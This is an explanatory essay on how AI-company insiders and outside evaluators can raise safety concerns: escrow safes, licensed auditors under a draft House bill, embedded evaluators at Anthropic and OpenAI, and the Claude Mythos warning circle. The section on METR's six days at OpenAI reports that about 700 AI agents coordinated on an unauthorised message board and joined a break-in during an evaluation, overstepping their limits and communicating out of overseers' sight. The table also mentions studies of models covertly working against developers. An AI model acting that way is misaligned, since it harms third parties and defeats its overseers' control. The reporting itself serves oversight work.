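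Psst describes all conversations with its legal team as privileged. That is reasonable for someone who asks for a lawyer and confirms on the form that she intends to seek legal advice. A record she saves only for herself has a much weaker claim to privilege, because she hasn't asked a lawyer anything.

Storing many reports together is risky because a collection of insiders' worst worries about AI companies would be far more valuable to a spy or a blackmailer than any one report. A thief would need both the database and the legal team's key to read the reports, but the unencrypted labels alone might show which company has employees worried about biological risks. Psst promises to fight any legal attempt to make it hand over deposits, but it could lose.

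Nora Trapp, who worked with Psst at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, built prototypes that would reduce this risk. Trapp explains in *Selfhood in the Shadows* how her system splits each encrypted report among several independently run servers, none of which can open it alone. When enough servers agree that a match has arrived, they send their fragments to the recipient, who recombines them and decrypts the result with a private key.

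Her method draws on secret sharing, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The sender picks a random line that starts at 7, such as

y = 7 + 4x

and gives the first server the point (1, 11), the second (2, 15) and the third (3, 19). Any two servers can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. One server alone can't, because lines from every possible starting value pass through its single point. Requiring more servers to agree means replacing the line with a curve that takes more points to pin down. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of wrap-around arithmetic, so a single point reveals nothing at all about the secret.

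Trapp also worked on how employees can prove where they work. One of her prototypes generates a random grocery list, which an employee emails from their work account to their personal one, and which looks like a shopping reminder to their employer. The company's mail server automatically adds a cryptographic signature to every message it sends, so the signed list proves that the employee controls a work account. Psst still describes the safe as a system in which the legal team holds the key and matches reports by company and area of work.

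Escrow works well when many people have each seen a small part of a problem. It works badly for the evaluator because so few people have opened her study that her report may never match another, and customers will be using the model while she waits. The company could also submit a fake report to learn whether anyone had complained. Psst keeps depositors apart, which would protect her unless she agreed to meet her supposed match.

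If she uses the safe anyway, she should deposit her account of the decision but not the transcripts. She could also store her hash commitment there as a private, dated record, which would later support her timeline without creating another dangerous document.

### Licensed auditors

An auditor may be entitled to read material that a lawyer or an outside expert shouldn't receive. Section 112 of the US House of Representatives draft would require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed auditor, officially an "independent verification organization", within a year of enactment. The auditor would report at least every six months on whether the company follows its safety framework and whether the framework is adequate.

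On request, the company would have to provide unredacted records, systems, staff and anything else the auditor reasonably needs, or face the same daily penalties as under Section 111. The company could impose security rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but the auditor's report would have to describe any material limit on access. The evaluator would only have to say, "Please read the release approval of 3 March and the study behind it." This request contains no biology, and the auditor would read the biological details under the company's own security.

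The draft also sets deadlines for problems that arise between audits. If an auditor determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within seven days. The company then has seven days to say what it plans to do, and must include the auditor's signed opinion on whether the plan is enough. If a company's failure to comply with Section 112 poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must refer the matter to the US Attorney General within seven days.

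However, these periods start when the auditor reaches a conclusion, and the draft sets no deadline for that. The evaluator could give an auditor the right date and document and then wait two months for a conclusion.

The company would choose and retain its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be agreeable. To counter this, the draft would require licensed auditors to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose where their money comes from. The director would also have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. But the draft would protect auditors from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophe occurred, except for wilful misconduct. A developer could presumably also replace a strict auditor with a milder licensed one at the end of a contract.

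An employee who speaks to an auditor would have little protection, because Section 113, the draft's whistleblower section, doesn't list auditors among the people she may tell. It does cover someone "working for the employer" who can investigate misconduct, but an independent auditor isn't supposed to work for the employer in any ordinary sense. Adding licensed auditors to the list would take a few words.

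Illinois' frontier AI law, SB 315, also requires audits, although the June draft might override it for three years. The state's general whistleblower statute may protect some disclosures to auditors, because it covers certain disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer. But the supervisor is expected to tell the employer about the disclosure, so employees can't count on anonymity.

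### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies, though no law requires it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model from outside misses a lot. Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. The evaluator's dispute is about a procedure, and someone with access to the company's records could read the release approval itself.

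Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the evaluators see evidence the company won't publish and share reasoned conclusions about the risks. SecureBio is probably better placed to judge a biological uplift study, while METR seems better placed to look at the decision.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while the nonprofits it has discussed pilots with would use their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess, and this seems to be the kind of relationship they meant. Nonprofits that use their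 own funding avoid this conflict, but they can afford fewer people.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and two accounts of their work: ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

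| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
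| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

None of the four is about biological misuse. An OpenAI employee with the evaluator's concern would have to persuade an assessor that it fell within an assignment about alignment or monitoring, but the concern would probably be outside the scope of such an assignment.

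An OpenAI employee would struggle to speak privately with Apollo's assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such programmes, and that it expects to give assessors deeper access over time.

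Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). This rule guards against rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. Apollo calls its right to describe such limits "meta-transparency", and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats it as essential to the arrangement.

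Mowshowitz called the programme a welcome step by credible evaluators but said it fell short of what Altman had promised. Judging by the published terms, he is right that it fell short, since employees don't normally need approval before talking to a colleague.

Such conversations look even riskier since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom blame their dismissal on contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), one of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues now fear the company will search their personal phones for messages to third parties. His account of their fears is secondhand and doesn't show that OpenAI has searched anyone's phone. Still, an employee would be wise to get written permission covering both the person and the subject before discussing a file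 with an embedded evaluator, because the evaluator's authority to read a document doesn't automatically give the employee authority to talk about it.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, shows that outsiders can learn a lot when a company lets them in, but that investigating thoroughly is difficult. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI.

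METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Three people dividing that material between them over six eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds for each item. The three investigators instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

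Mother Jones presents this as a reason to doubt the investigation. The three may well have missed things, but they disclosed this weakness themselves, and they still gave the public a far more detailed account than it would otherwise have had from anyone except OpenAI.

Their shortage of time also suggests that employees can help investigators by telling them where to look. They already had access to more material than they could read, so a colleague who told them which day's logs to open would have helped them more, and put less at risk, than one who handed over another thousand pages. But outside evaluators who are present only by invitation can't compel anyone to do anything. A lawsuit is slower than a site visit, but the company can't end it by withdrawing an invitation. ITPro reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over what he called a loss of control, describing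 the Hugging Face incident as one of 80.

### Who heard about Claude Mythos Preview

Companies also choose outside recipients for their own warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic told 12 mostly large technology and finance companies and about 40 other organisations about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, so that they could find and fix vulnerable software before others had similar models. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, complained that the recipients included no AI accountability organisation, labour union or other civil society group.

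Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras accepted that Anthropic was right to warn people, but objected that companies that profit from AI had discussed its dangers without anyone present whose job was to represent the public. Scorah and Petras co-founded Psst and now run Back Channel, an alliance of accountability groups, so they were partly asking for their own field to be included, though that doesn't make their complaint wrong.

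The security case for a small circle is strong. Anyone who knows about an unpatched flaw can exploit it, sell it or lose it to a thief, while only the people who maintain the software can fix it. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with 12 recipients and about 41% with 52. Adding ten more groups to the 52 would raise it to about 46%. The 1% is invented and real leaks aren't independent, but each added recipient carries some risk, and an accountability group that can't patch anything does little to offset it.

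This argument applies to the vulnerabilities, but not to how Anthropic chose the companies, when it expected to finish patching, or what would make it release the model more widely. An accountability group could have used all of that information, and leaking it would have helped an attacker very little. Anthropic could have briefed such groups on it separately and left the technical details with the maintainers.

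Anthropic's public reports covered some of this, but only the selected companies could ask questions and influence what happened next. An accountability group could have asked Anthropic who would decide that the model was safe to release, and on what evidence, without seeing any vulnerability details.
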